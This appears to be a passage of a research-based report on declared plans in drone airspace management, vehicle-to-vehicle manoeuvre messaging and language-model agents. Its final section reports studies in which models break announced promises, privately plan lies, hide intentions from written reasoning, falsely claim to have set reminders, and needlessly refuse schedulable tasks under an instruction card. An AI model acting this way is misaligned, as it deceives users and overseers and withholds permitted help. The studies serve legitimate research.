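The standard also includes aggregate conformance monitoring, which checks an operator's record over many flights. A supplier or the operator calculates the share of flight time the drones spent inside their blocks and compares it with the target. If the share is too low, the operator receives a notification. The cause could be badly drawn blocks, a wrong estimate of how accurately the drones fly, or poor operating procedures.

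This is a calibration audit for a declared 95%, and it has the same weaknesses as other audits that only count misses. A fleet could pass even if its drones often left their declared blocks near a busy depot, where other operators rely on their declarations most. The operator that reserved a whole suburb would also pass. A regulator could address both problems by also recording the size of the blocks and counting conformance separately for flights with another drone nearby.

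### What happened in flight tests

NASA tested an early form of the system before the standard existed. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) analysed 327 live and simulated flights over cities in Nevada and Texas. Operators could agree to let their plans overlap and keep their drones apart by other means, and they did so for 208 pairs of flights. Another eight pairs, all simulated, overlapped without an agreement. In seven of the eight, the same supplier managed both flights. Some suppliers had apparently checked new plans against other suppliers' flights but not against their own.

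Priority flights caused more trouble. When 21 of them appeared at short notice, their plans overlapped those of 64 ordinary flights, and 15 of the 64 still overlapped when the priority flights took off.

In one of these cases, one operator's broken declaration led to another's violation. A live drone took off on a plan that overlapped a simulated drone's plan, without an agreement. An area closure then took effect with only a couple of minutes' notice. The live drone had permission to enter the closed area and flew there, but its operator did not update its plan, so the drone left its declared blocks. The simulated drone was already inside the closed area without permission and had to leave. Its only way down led through the airspace the live drone had declared, so it had to break the rules too. Counting violations would not have shown that only one of the operators had caused the problem.

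The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tested the finished standard with six suppliers at sites in New York, Virginia and Texas. FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) counts how many flights left their declared blocks or times. The testers had staged some of these departures to see how the system would react:

| | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 105 | 255 |
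| Staged departures | 36 | 16 |
| Unplanned departures | 5 | 34 |
| Average delay before other suppliers knew | 1.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Delay in the slowest 5% of cases | 4.5 seconds or more | 7.3 seconds or more |
| Longest delay | 272 seconds | 84 seconds |

Drones in Virginia and Texas mostly departed from their plans because they strayed out of their blocks, stayed beyond the end time or had software failures. The report suggests that the New York figure, about 5% of flights, may indicate that drones can stay inside their blocks 95% of the time, but the share of flights that depart from their plans is not the share of time spent outside the blocks. If one flight in twenty leaves its blocks for two seconds, the fleet conforms almost all the time, and a fleet could reach 95% even if every flight left its blocks briefly.

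The standard allows five seconds for notifying other suppliers. The New York site met this limit in 95% of cases, and the other sites did not. At 15 metres per second, a drone travels 110 metres in 7.3 seconds and about 4 kilometres in 272 seconds. The FAA thinks problems with data collection may explain some of the longest delays.

The tests also revealed gaps in the rules and the software. The FAA lists aggregate monitoring among the parts of the standard that suppliers had yet to implement properly. The standard gave no clear guidance for a high-priority flight whose route crosses a low-priority drone that has already left its declared blocks and may be unable to move. Some suppliers could not change a plan during a flight, so the operator had to land first. Most operators did get a plan accepted at the first attempt, because they could see everyone else's plans.

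### How rare departures need to be

Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, ask when advance planning is enough by itself and when suppliers also need to share departures live. Let *q* be the probability that a flight departs from its plan. On average this happens halfway through and invalidates half of the flight's blocks, so any given block is invalid with probability *q*/2. A pair of flights is protected only if both have valid blocks. With *m* flights per flight hour there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that planning protects all of them is

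$$\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right)^{m(m-1)} .$$

Suppose drones would collide once in 10,000 flight hours without planning, and the target is once in 10 million. Planning can then fail at most one time in 1,000. Under the formula, about one flight in 3,000 can depart from its plan if there are three flights per flight hour, and about one in 45,000 if there are ten.

Unplanned departures in the FAA's tests were more than a hundred times as frequent as one in 3,000. Those tests used immature software and deliberately complicated scenarios, so commercial fleets should do better. The model overstates the risk by letting a single invalid pair cancel the protection for every flight, but understates it by assuming that drones with valid blocks never collide. Even as a rough guide, it suggests that a 95% share of flight time is far too loose a requirement if operators rely on planning alone. In busy airspace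 they also need live notifications, whose usefulness depends on the delays that the FAA measured.

### Daily use in Texas

Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) reports that the first operational system in the United States began in North Texas in March 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of the university's project report, adds that the participants implemented conflict detection and aggregate monitoring, so they have at least begun to close the gap that the FAA found. The summary gives no conformance rates.

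The delivery companies Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 drone deliveries in overlapping airspace at two sites near Dallas in January and February 2026, according to company figures reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026). At one site, Wing's base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. They report that the automated traffic management system resolved every overlap between their plans and that there were no airspace conflicts.

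This shows that competitors can exchange declarations automatically, thousands of times a month. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a system that rejects overlapping plans should produce no overlapping plans, whether or not the drones then stay inside their blocks. Collisions would also have been unlikely without planning. If each of the 8,000 deliveries took 15 minutes, the drones flew for 2,000 hours in total. At the rate assumed above for drones without planning, one collision per 10,000 hours, the expected number of collisions is 0.2. It would be more informative to know how large the blocks were and what share of the time each company's drones stayed inside them.

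### The law in the United States and the European Union

American operators currently need case-by-case approval to share airspace in this way. The FAA added collisions between drones to its risk policy in 2023, when commercial routes in North Texas were beginning to overlap. It has since accepted the use of the system by ANRA Technologies, DroneUp, Wing and Zipline. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, a form for these approvals, requires suppliers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted set of automated tests.

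A general rule, Part 108, would replace much of this for flights beyond the operator's sight. According to FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report TAMU*, the proposed version would require operators of higher-risk flights, such as those over populated areas in uncontrolled airspace, to have advance planning to avoid conflicts, conformance monitoring, and equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft. Operators could choose how to meet these requirements, and approved data service providers could supply the planning and monitoring. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so these requirements were not yet law.

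The European Union has had binding rules for longer. Its U-space regulation, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, has applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a member state designates as U-space. An operator there needs authorisation from a certified service provider before each flight, and the provider must check the request against other flights. Requests of equal priority are handled first come, first served, as under the ASTM standard. Each member state decides whether to require conformance monitoring, so an operator may have to declare its airspace without any service checking whether its drone stays inside.

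## How road vehicles broadcast planned manoeuvres

A car about to change lanes broadcasts a radio message to nearby equipped vehicles, and each of them determines how to use it. Engineers call this vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X. Cars rely on broadcasts because they can't look up other drivers' plans in a directory, as a drone's service supplier can. The oldest V2X messages describe only a car's current state, such as its position and speed. Standards bodies in America and Europe are now adding messages about planned manoeuvres.

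### Four classes of cooperation

SAE, an engineering society that sets many vehicle standards, divides cooperative driving into four classes. The European standards body ETSI describes them in *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024):

| Class | Example | What the sender must do | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status sharing | "I am here, moving at 13 metres per second" | Nothing further | Nothing |
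| Intent sharing | "I plan to change lanes" | Nothing further | Nothing |
| Agreement seeking | "May I move in ahead of you?" | Obtain consent before going ahead | Accept, decline or propose something else, and cooperate if it accepts |
| Prescriptive | "Clear this lane", from a police car | Hold special permission | Check the instruction and follow it |

FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, reproduces SAE's definition of intent sharing. Under this definition, receivers need not act on a shared plan, and everyone must drive competently whatever others do. The definition doesn't require the sender to keep to its plan either. So a car that merges because another car announced it would slow down is still responsible for checking that the other car slows.

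*Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) simulates a stronger form of declaration, in which a car commits to a subset of its five possible actions, such as "keep going or slow down", and always complies. The car must also use every action in the subset at least once, which stops it from declaring a wide range of actions just to keep its options open. A real car would need some outside enforcement to make the commitment credible.

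Cars can agree on a manoeuvre explicitly, with each car sending a message that it accepts, or implicitly. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) explains that in an implicit protocol, a car planning to change lanes checks whether another car's announced path changes to make room, and treats the new path as consent. This inference can be wrong, since the other car may have slowed for another reason.

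Even a prescriptive message leaves the receiving vehicle in control. In ETSI's version, that vehicle checks the instruction and decides whether to accept it.

### What the messages contain

SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) was the first edition of the American standard for these messages. According to ETSI's summary, a message breaks a manoeuvre into steps. Each step specifies the vehicle that will carry it out, the vehicles it affects, its timing and the piece of road it needs. The sender can describe that piece of road as a box at a fixed position, similar to a drone's block of airspace; as a box next to one or two named vehicles, so that it can move with the traffic; or as an area along a path.

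ETSI's study proposes a different format for Europe, built around paths. A car can send up to 16 of them in one message, of three kinds:

- The reference trajectory is the path it is currently following.
- A requested trajectory is a path it would prefer but needs another car's help to drive.
- An alternative trajectory is a path it would accept in order to help another car.

Each path has a cost between −1 and 1. ETSI takes this scheme from the German research project IMAGinE, in which a positive cost on the reference trajectory means that the car needs help and a negative cost means that it is willing to help. Paths in that project extended about 30 seconds ahead.

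The cost expresses a preference, and the proposed message has no field for the probability that the car will follow its path, although it does include a confidence ellipse for the car's current position. ETSI prefers to describe paths by polynomials partly because they offer "(theoretical) infinite accuracy", which refers to how exactly the message can reproduce the planned curve. A car can still depart from a precisely described plan, for example by braking for a dog. Sender and receiver may also use different maps, which adds an error that neither has stated.

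European cars can also include a planned path in their regular awareness message, which otherwise reports position and speed. Cars send this optional path about once a second, according to *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025). This format allows for some uncertainty, as the documentation of ROS, a widely used set of robotics software, lists one confidence value for each predicted point's horizontal position and another for its altitude. ETSI's data dictionary also allows optional information for generating a shape from the path. As with the robot's ten-second path, confidence in each point doesn't give the coverage for the whole path.

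A car needs to send a new message when its plan changes, but Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues warned in 2023 that very frequent messages could saturate the radio channel. In their 2025 simulations, a car sends its plan again when the plan has changed significantly or when more than a second has passed since the last message. A small change can therefore go unannounced for up to a second, during which a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33 metres.

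### One lane change, step by step

Suppose car A is catching up with a lorry and wants to move left, but car B is in the way. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulate a protocol that follows the SAE standard. It allows A to ask for help only if A expects to benefit from the lane change within the next 5 seconds and the change would be safe if B braked at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then held its speed.

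| Second | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Sends a request and expects to finish at second 5 | |
| 0.1 | Repeats the request | Receives it and sends a response agreeing |
| 0.2 | Starts sending confirmations, one every 0.1 seconds | Begins to brake |
| 1.2 | | Stops braking and holds its speed |
| 5.0 | Finishes the lane change and stops confirming | |

By second 5, B is between 8 and 9 metres further back than if it had not braked.

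Two timeouts deal with failures. If B hasn't responded by second 1, A cancels the request. If A hasn't finished by second 8, 3 seconds after its original estimate, the manoeuvre counts as a failure and the agreement ends. The lorry may have braked, or a third car may have moved into the gap. The timeout frees both cars without anyone needing to know why the manoeuvre failed, but B has then slowed down for nothing.

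### How much shared plans help

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated this protocol on a 5-kilometre highway with three lanes in each direction, where four vehicles in five were cars and the rest trucks. In one version, car A predicted the traffic by assuming that the nearest vehicles would keep their current speeds. In the other, it knew their plans. Some runs had a stationary vehicle blocking the right-hand lane. The table shows the share of agreed lane changes that succeeded, and the number of failures per vehicle per hour:

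| Road | Vehicles per km per lane | Success, constant speed | Success, shared plans | Failures, constant speed | Failures, shared plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 57.3% | 85.2% | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Clear | 25 | 41.0% | 79.1% | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Blocked lane | 15 | 55.3% | 84.6% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Blocked lane | 25 | 47.3% | 78.9% | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement came from cars not starting lane changes that would have failed. On the clear road at the lower density, successful changes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour, while failures fell by more than three quarters. In heavier traffic, successes rose from 5.1 to 6.2. Avoiding a failed attempt still helps, because it spares other cars from braking unnecessarily.

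These gains are probably close to an upper bound. The researchers calculated each simulated vehicle's future path with the same rules that the simulator used to move it, so the plans were nearly exact and none were deliberately false. Every vehicle took part. The remaining failures were mostly due to events more than 500 metres ahead, beyond the range of the calculation.

The comparison also favours shared plans because car A took account of all vehicles up to 500 metres ahead when it had them, but only its nearest neighbours when it did not. Assuming constant acceleration instead of constant speed gave similar results, but a predictor trained on real traffic, or one that looked further ahead, might have narrowed the gap.

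### Working out conflicts from declared bounds

A human driver can't give an exact path for the next ten seconds, and an automated car may have reason not to. In *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024), a vehicle instead sends limits on its speed and acceleration, which form an intent envelope without a coverage level. For example, it might declare that for the next 8 seconds it will stay in the left lane, drive at 29 to 32 metres per second, and keep its acceleration between −0.7 and 0.9 metres per second squared.

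The receiver uses the limits in what the researchers call conflict analysis, which they had introduced in *Conflict Analysis for Cooperative Maneuvering With Status and Intent Sharing* (2023). Suppose it wants to merge ahead of a car on the main road. The answer falls into one of three cases:

- Conflict is excluded if the receiver can merge ahead safely whatever the other car does within its limits.
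- Conflict is possible if the outcome depends on what the other car does.
- Conflict is certain if the receiver can't merge ahead safely whatever the other car does.

To check for the first case, the receiver calculates two times. *T*₁ is the earliest moment at which the main-road car could reach the merging area, if it accelerates as hard as its declaration allows. *T*₀ is the moment at which the receiver will have left that area. It can go first if

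$$T_0 < T_1 .$$

An automated receiver can base *T*₀ on its fastest acceptable merge because it controls its own speed, but a system that advises a human driver has to use that driver's slowest usual merge.

In an invented example, the main-road car is 150 metres away and moving at 13.4 metres per second, and the receiver needs 9 seconds to get clear. If the receiver knows only the other car's position and speed, it has to allow for hard acceleration. At 3 metres per second squared, up to a top speed of 20 metres per second, the other car could arrive in 7.9 seconds, so the receiver has to wait. If the other car has declared that it will stay below 13.8 metres per second for the next 10 seconds, it can't arrive for about 10.8 seconds, so the receiver can go.

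Wang and colleagues tried this with two human-driven cars at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. One approached on the main road from 150 metres away, sending its position and speed ten times a second and its limits once a second. The other waited to merge from a standstill, and a computer on board warned its driver when merging ahead was no longer guaranteed to be safe. They also simulated a merge onto a real highway near Ann Arbor, using recorded driving. A later warning leaves the driver more time to go first:

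| Situation | Warning without declared limits | Warning with declared limits |
|---|---|---|
| Test track, approaching car on cruise control at 30 mph | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |
| Test track, approaching driver slowing from 30 mph | 2.8 s | 5.0 s |
| Simulated highway, limits declared 5 s ahead | 3.1 s | 4.3 s |
| Simulated highway, limits declared 10 s ahead | 3.1 s | 5.2 s |

On the test track, the two approaches looked almost the same at first, so without declarations the warnings came at almost the same time. The declarations showed that one driver was about to slow down.

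No merge that began before the warning led to a conflict. Some merges that began after the warning also avoided conflict, because the system allowed for a slower merge than the driver made. In one run, the warning switched off after the driver pulled away briskly.

The guarantee of safety depends on the approaching car staying within its declared limits. The researchers set these limits from the lowest and highest values recorded while the car repeated the same manoeuvre, so it might fall outside them on a later run. If cars declared limits with 95% coverage, the receiver would have to decide how much risk to accept before treating a conflict as ruled out.

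The simulated highway results are even more optimistic. The simulation took the limits from the approaching car's actual future movements, so the car could never break them, and declaring further ahead had almost no disadvantage. Real drivers would need wider limits to cover a longer period, which would cancel some of the gain.

On a rural highway, most messages arrived at distances of up to 200 metres and a few at 1,000 metres, while on an urban highway reception fell off at shorter distances. But when the simulated car sent its limits every 0.1 seconds, the warning time hardly changed even if only 20% of messages arrived. If losses are independent, the chance of receiving at least one of the ten messages sent each second is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and each message covers the next several seconds.

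Shared plans can also save energy. Toyota Motor North America's *Benefits of Intent-sharing for platooning* (2025) describes a closed-track test in which a car followed a virtual leader with a gap of 0.7 seconds. The car drew 62.1 kilowatts when it had the leader's plan, about a fifth less than the 78.6 kilowatts it drew with existing cooperative cruise control.

### When it is worth asking

A car can use the same calculation to decide when to negotiate. In *Negotiation in Cooperative Maneuvering using Conflict Analysis*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) consider a car that wants to turn right onto a main road ahead of an approaching car. If the calculation rules out a conflict, the turning car can go. If a conflict is certain, it should wait, because the method treats the other car's declared limits as non-negotiable. It should negotiate only when a conflict is possible but not certain.

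The approaching car then calculates for itself whether it can comfortably arrive second. If it can, it accepts. If that depends on how quickly the turning car moves, it accepts with a deadline, such as "be clear within 8 seconds". If no permitted behaviour of the two cars would let it arrive second, it refuses.

At Mcity, with the main-road car approaching at 30 mph, the turning car had 8.1 seconds in which it could go first when the cars negotiated, and 7.5 seconds with shared limits alone. A reply that took 0.6 seconds would cancel this gain. Replies took 0.03 seconds on average in the test, but they could take longer on a crowded channel, and at higher speeds a shorter delay would remove the benefit. The lane-change protocol above lets a car wait up to a second for an answer. Lane changing is a different manoeuvre, but the long wait suggests that designers should check whether agreements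 reached near the time limit still bring a benefit.

### False plans

V2X senders sign their messages with digital certificates. A valid signature shows a receiver that the message came from a legitimate participant, such as a registered car or traffic light, but not that the content is true. A registered car can still sign a false plan, for example if it is faulty.

Receivers can partly make up for this by checking whether a message is plausible. Häfner and colleagues note that today's V2X warnings go to human drivers, and that cars check them against their own sensor data, for example to see whether there is a traffic jam ahead. Sensors are less useful for checking a plan because they measure only the present, so the receiver has to predict the rest.

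A receiver can immediately detect a false plan that is physically impossible, such as a lorry declaring that it will reach motorway speed in two seconds. It can also immediately detect one that contradicts its measurements, such as a car declaring a top speed of 13.8 metres per second while the receiver's radar measures 16. A false plan that the car could easily carry out is much harder to detect. Suppose a car declares that it will start braking at 2 metres per second squared in 3 seconds, but then continues at the same speed. For the first 3 seconds, it moves exactly as an honest car would. After another *t* seconds, it is *t*² metres ahead of its declared position. A receiver that can locate the car to within 2 metres therefore detects the difference about 1.4 seconds after the braking should have started, or 4.4 seconds after the announcement. Another car relying on the announcement may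 have pulled out by then.

A car can lie about what it is willing to do without being caught, because its driving can still match its declaration. Suppose a main-road car is 100 metres from a junction and would be willing to slow to 10 metres per second. It could then arrive as late as second 10, which leaves room for a turning car that needs 9 seconds. If it instead declares that it won't go below 12.5 metres per second, its latest arrival is second 8, and the turning car has to wait. The main-road car then drives at 13 metres per second, so its declaration has perfect fidelity even though the car was willing to go slower. The cost values in ETSI's proposed message have the same weakness, since a car could always report that it badly needs help.

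In 2023, Häfner and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed studies of security for cooperative manoeuvres, and they argued that the field first had to define "sufficient" security. Success at detecting false positions would be weak evidence that a system can detect false plans, because a receiver can check a claimed position against its sensors immediately. Tests of false plans should report the share detected, how long detection takes, and whether the receiver still has time to brake.

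It is also unclear who would be liable if one car crashed because it relied on another's message. Häfner and colleagues compare this with automated parking in Germany, where the infrastructure operator is liable if it was directing the car. Two cars that negotiate with each other have no such operator.

### Standards and trials by 2026

The American standard has existed since March 2023, but the European one has taken longer. A 2026 paper, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, still calls ETSI's specification for the manoeuvre message "ongoing". ETSI is further along with the awareness message and published a new version of that specification, *Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2*, in May 2026.

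Researchers have moved from simulations to working prototypes. In the 2026 paper, a car driving automatically on a highway receives another car's request to cut in and slows down to open a gap. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) tests the messages under controlled conditions at junctions without traffic lights, and includes the paths of vulnerable road users in the coordination. *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) uses implicit agreement to give buses and emergency vehicles priority. These projects show that the messages can work between vehicles prepared for them, which is easier than making them work between any two cars that meet.

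Häfner and colleagues expected adoption to be slow for a similar reason. A car can use warnings from roadside equipment as soon as its owner buys it, but it can negotiate only with a partner that is also equipped to do so. Manufacturers could speed up adoption by installing the hardware early and activating it by software update once enough cars have it, but they would have to guess years in advance how much computing power the cars will need.

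## Whether language-model agents do what they announce

An agent built on a language model can announce a plan in ordinary words, such as "I'll contribute all five tokens". Researchers can compare the announcement with what the agent does, and often with what it wrote privately beforehand. Most experiments of this kind use small games in which announcements are not binding and name a single action without a probability, so they provide much more evidence about fidelity and honesty than about calibration.

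### Assigned promises in one-shot games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on six games. In three games, the agent chooses between two actions. It decides whether to volunteer for a task that somebody has to do, whether to order a cheap or an expensive meal when the group splits the bill, or whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half the group goes. In the other three, it picks a number from 0 to 5, which is its catch from a shared lake, its payment into a common pool, or its effort on a project whose reward depends on the member who contributes the least effort.

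Each model received a prompt containing a prewritten announcement presented as its own and the announcements of two to four other agents, then chose its actual action. The prompts covered every possible announcement, so all the models faced the same situations. On average, the models departed from their assigned announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

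A model that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance in half of the two-action scenarios and a sixth of the number scenarios, so its departure rate would average 66.7% over the six games. GPT-5-mini's rate was also 66.7%. The overall rate of 56.6% is only ten points lower, which suggests that the announcements had some influence on most models, but not much.

Breaking a promise does not always hurt anyone. Suppose three agents fish a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced a catch of 2, and the others have announced 4 each. If all keep their word, the total is 10 and everyone gets nothing. If the first agent catches 1 instead, it saves the lake and keeps its fish. Shi and colleagues sort departures into four types, assuming that the other agents do what they announced:

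| Type of departure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often agents made it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better | 19.3% |

The types are not equally available in every game. In the meal and token games, for example, every profitable departure harms the group, so part of the difference between the first two rows may come from the games. Some sabotage looks like a failed gamble or poor arithmetic, as when an agent catches so many fish that the lake collapses.

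GPT-5.1 then graded the reasons the models gave for 20,428 departures. About half (10,132) did not mention the announcement. About one in six (3,326) either called the departure something like a lie or a broken promise, or reasoned about it strategically, for example by noting that others might also deviate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had supposedly announced that it would catch nothing, took five fish and explained that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". The share of reasons that named the breach or treated it strategically was 40% for Qwen3-235B and 3% for GPT-5-mini.

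Shi and colleagues conclude that in most cases of promise-breaking, models seem to pursue payoffs without reflection. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so the absence of the announcement from a model's answer is weak evidence that the model overlooked it. The models also had little reason to act on announcements they had not made.

### Private plan, public announcement, action

In a follow-up, the agents made their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick through the same six games in groups of five. Each group played ten rounds, and each round had four steps:

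1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take, what it will announce, and how it will respond to the others.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, each seeing the announcements before its own.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its action.
4. Each agent learns what everyone did and rates its trust in the others from 1 to 5. It sees these ratings in the next round.

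The table shows how often agents departed from their announcements when all five ran the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those departures that the agent had already set out in its private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Crowded bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
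| Volunteering | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Common pool | 25% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The rates run from 0%, for Claude in the weakest-link game, to 98.6%, for Llama in the bar game. No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Llama did what it announced about fish nine times in ten but almost never did what it announced about meals, so a model's record in one kind of situation does little to predict its behavior in another.

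In the cases where agents most often departed from their announcements, they had nearly always planned to do so. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game. It usually planned to do what it announced, then changed its plan after reading the other agents' messages. These announcements were honest when GPT-5.2 made them, even though their fidelity was poor.

Two features of the prompts may have increased the number of planned lies. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may suggest that the two can differ. Later prompts included the agent's plan, so an agent that had planned a lie read it again just before acting.

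Some models became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the bill game, but only 6% in the second. It still ordered the expensive meal but now announced it, so it had not become more cooperative. In the common-pool game, GPT and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first and fewer than 10% by the end. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 as its agents contributed more. GPT's groups were no better off, ending with an average payoff of 5.03, almost exactly what agents earn when nobody contributes.

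Llama's behaviour in the bill game shows why a high rate of broken promises can be harmless. Each agent earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. An agent that alone orders the expensive meal earns 6.80. Llama's agents nearly always announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99 on average. GPT's agents broke almost as many promises, but they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2.00.

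When there are only two possible actions, anyone who notices that an agent always does the opposite of what it says can predict its actions perfectly. Llama's agents gained no trust this way, though. They rated one another 1.07 on average, close to the minimum, even though their partners kept treating them better than announced. The same habit reduced their earnings in the bar game, where all five Llama agents typically announced that they would go and then stayed at home, when two of them could have gone and earned 10 each.

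### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. In the bill game, a Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Both gaps were wider when the Llama agent announced last, after hearing the others.

The proposed explanation is that the models respond to announcements differently. Llama tends to treat the others' announcements as commitments, ordering the cheap meal when they announce it. GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive meal anyway. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap meal in nearly all rounds with other Llama agents, about half of those with Claude, and about a third of those with GPT.

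This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Agents in the all-Llama groups ordered the cheap meal even though their partners had announced the expensive one, so Llama does not simply follow what others say. The gap also reversed in one arrangement, where two Llama agents joined three GPT agents and the reported payoffs were 4.38 for Llama and 1.53 for GPT. A direct test would be to change only the other agents' announcements and see whether Llama's choice changes.

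In some groups that mixed Claude and GPT, both models began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. An operator who watched only the trust ratings would wrongly conclude that cooperation had improved.

### What written reasoning can hide

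A model's private plan is also generated text, and it may not describe the computation that produces the action. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined this in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Agents instructed to deceive their partners broke 84% of their pledges to cooperate.

A classifier that read only the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling which pledges they meant to keep, while one that read the model's internal activations did so perfectly. However, the researchers recorded those activations as the model stated its chosen action, when the network has to represent that action to write it. The agents had also meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 pledges. The experiment is therefore good evidence that written reasoning can leave out an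 intention, but weak evidence that a similar classifier could expose a false announcement early enough to help a receiver.

### When announcements help

In other experiments, even very short messages made agents far more cooperative. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a stag hunt together. Without messages, the agents never chose to hunt the stag. When each could first send one word, they chose it 96.7% of the time. Groups of two pairs of related models chose it 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them.

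This contrast with the broken promises has a simple explanation: announcing the hunt is self-committing, as with the heavy crate. When the researchers moved to a common-pool game in which agents could pay to punish one another, the effect of messages depended on the payoffs:

| Pool multiplier | Contributions without messages | Contributions with messages | Average payoff without messages | Average payoff with messages |
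|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes. Messages led agents to contribute more, but other agents exploited and punished those that did, and average payoffs fell by almost a third. With a multiplier of 4.0, an agent gets back the whole token, so it loses nothing by contributing and has no reason to break a promise to contribute.

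Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that messages also help agents recover from mistakes. Their software reversed one action in ten at random, so an agent could not be sure whether its partner had defected on purpose. When agents were told only to maximise their payoff and both had defected, they returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. These agents broke about 1% of their pledges to cooperate.

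In a four-player game about keeping a shared resource clean, messages mainly helped an agent instructed to deceive. Playing with three well-meaning agents, it earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The other players could not exclude the liar from the clean resource, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with a partner that lies.

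### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) studies promises like this. An observer who knows the agent's tools can identify such a promise as soon as the agent makes it. A robot that sends the message "valid for 15 seconds unless I repeat it" similarly needs a timer to trigger the repeat.

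Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory across conversations, and gave them to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and the prompt did not describe their limits, 45.9% of responses failed. In 37.2% of responses, the agent made a promise it could not keep, and in 8.7% it falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses. It mostly explained that it could not do what the user asked.

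They tried three remedies on the open-weight models. One states the agent's limits in the prompt. Another is a card of instructions, which tells the agent never to promise a later action unless it has scheduled it. In the last, a checker reads each reply, and the model rewrites any reply that the checker flags. These are the results for agents with no tools and for agents with a scheduler:

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra needless refusals with a scheduler |
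|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the limits | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Instruction card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

An agent without tools can't refuse needlessly, because it can't fulfil any of the requests. When models had a scheduler, the instruction card led them to decline reminders they could have set. Rewriting scores best in the table, but it raised needless refusals by 5 points for agents with a memory tool. It also doesn't change what the agent does, so the user learns that there is no reminder but still doesn't get one.

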